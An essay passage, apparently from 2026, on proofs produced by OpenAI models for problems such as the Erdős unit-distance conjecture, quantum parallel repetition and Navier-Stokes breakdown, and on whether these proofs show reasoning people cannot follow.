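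People can sometimes absorb an AI's idea quickly, as they did with the May 2026 proof that was so hard to translate into Lean. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved this conjecture with tools from algebraic number theory, a field that people had developed for other purposes. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper in which they checked the argument and explained it in ordinary mathematical language. People already had the ideas but had not thought to combine them in this way.

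An OpenAI model solved one of the computer scientist Henry Yuen's favourite open problems. It concerns a game in which two players answer questions without communicating and can't always win. If they play many copies at once, their chance of winning all of them should fall exponentially, as 0.9 does when repeatedly multiplied by itself. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance falls for players who share quantum particles, but he could only show a slower rate. The model proved that it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says the proof starts where his paper left off and adds tricks that specialists in other fields probably knew between them. He presumed it was correct but still needed time to digest it.

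The Navier-Stokes proof also has precursors in human work. In 1895, Osborne Reynolds described how fluctuations carry momentum in a turbulent fluid. Lei and Ren list several later lines of work that use oscillations to produce a required flow of momentum or follow short waves through a moving fluid.

Buckmaster traces his work with Alpöge to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing flows that break down under an outside force. He says that he and Alpöge did not invent this programme, and nor did a language model. But he had not seen OpenAI's proof when he wrote this. According to Lei and Ren, the constructions that follow Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa add layers of ripples, each finer than the last and each growing with the help of the flow built so far, whereas OpenAI's ripples supply the momentum missing from one collapsing vortex. So people had found the general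 strategy of looking for a breakdown under a smooth force, but OpenAI's proof does not simply extend their constructions.

Buckmaster told NPR that he suspects OpenAI knew more about his and Alpöge's approach than it has disclosed. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs, and *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* concludes that the public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. If the agents did have a hint, we would learn less from the proof about what a machine thinks of by itself.

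Every proof that experts have explained so far uses concepts they knew or could quickly learn. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit complains that he sees few new ideas in the Yang-Mills material. However, the proofs that experts explained first may be the least strange. The models also learned mathematics from human papers and worked on problems that people had posed. A machine that developed its own mathematics from scratch, as AlphaZero developed its own chess, might do something much less familiar.

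### The proof and the thinking behind it

Defenders of the universality thesis can fairly say that an unreadable proof is not evidence of an alien mind, since the best-studied example became readable once people rewrote it. But the fact that a patient person could check each step of a Lean proof by hand doesn't show that the proof contains nothing beyond us. Like Turing's clerk, that person could follow every rule without knowing what the calculation is about.

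People now accept theorems before anyone can explain them, and if machines keep producing proofs faster than people can digest them, more and more of mathematics will be like this. That supports only the weak version of the alien-reasoning hypothesis, which is about what people can grasp in a useful time. The strong version would need a proof that people could never explain. A few months of difficulty is no sign of such a proof, since mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove Fermat's claim.

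Neither side can tell much from these proofs about how the machines reasoned. Lei and Ren explain why OpenAI's construction works, but not how the agents came to try it. The explanation may be in the 130 billion tokens or in the activity of the network that produced them. OpenAI gave Yuen a document about its model's reasoning, and he found it "interesting but opaque". Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to disprove his hypothesis and explain the thinking behind the disproof, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. He and his fellow reviewers have asked OpenAI for all the raw data behind its proof, and the company has agreed to publish the data.
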